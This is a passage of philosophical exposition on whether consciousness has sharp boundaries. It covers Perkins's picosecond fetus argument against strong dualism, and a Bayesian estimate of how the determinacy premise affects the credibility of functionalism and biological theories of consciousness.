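Perkins illustrates a drawback of strong dualism by dividing a pregnancy into picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. Suppose a fetus definitely isn't conscious at one point and definitely is six months, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ picoseconds, later. According to strong dualism, the fetus is definitely unconscious at one of those picoseconds and definitely conscious at the next. Even the fastest nerve impulses, at about 120 metres per second, travel about the width of a hydrogen atom in a picosecond. Perkins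 finds this sudden change deeply counterintuitive but grants that people who are sure consciousness has no borderline cases may take the reasoning as an argument for strong dualism.

Dualists can at least explain the sharp boundary by appealing to a law of nature. Physical laws contain exact numbers, such as the strength of gravity, that we may have to accept without explanation, and a law that produces experience might likewise contain an exact threshold. An identity theorist can't say this, because if experience just is a kind of brain activity, there is nothing separate for the law to produce. The dualist's law has to be exact, though, because a law that gave experience to every "sufficiently complex" brain would leave it as unsettled as before whether borderline brains have experience.

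Perkins also describes forms of dualism that allow borderline consciousness. In one, it is vague whether certain physical properties are kinds of experience. In another, borderline creatures have fundamental properties of a third kind, neither physical nor clearly experiential. A dualist who accepts either view rejects the determinacy premise.

### How much the argument favours the rivals

The vagueness version counts against any theory that gives consciousness no exact boundary, which includes most brain-based and biological theories as well as computational functionalism. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that functionalism is true, a 40 per cent chance that consciousness is some gradual biological property, and a 20 per cent chance that one of the precise theories is true. They also think our strong sense that consciousness is all-or-nothing is twice as likely if consciousness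 is precise as if it is vague. By Bayes' theorem, taking that sense as evidence gives each option a probability of one third, so functionalism becomes less likely but remains as likely as the biological view.

If this person became certain of the determinacy premise, their credence in both functionalism and the biological theories would drop to zero. They would then have to accept something like conscious particles, experience in very simple devices, or a fetus that becomes conscious within a trillionth of a second. Anyone who finds all of these harder to believe than borderline consciousness has a reason to doubt the premise.

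The plurality version does more to favour some rivals over functionalism, namely theories that tie each experience to a specific physical quantity. On those theories, regrouping a system's states doesn't create new experiences. But the same tie restricts which creatures can share an experience. A reader who is confident that octopuses feel pain, and doubts that they share the relevant physical quantity with us, may reasonably prefer functionalism, even if it implies that a system might occasionally have a second mind.
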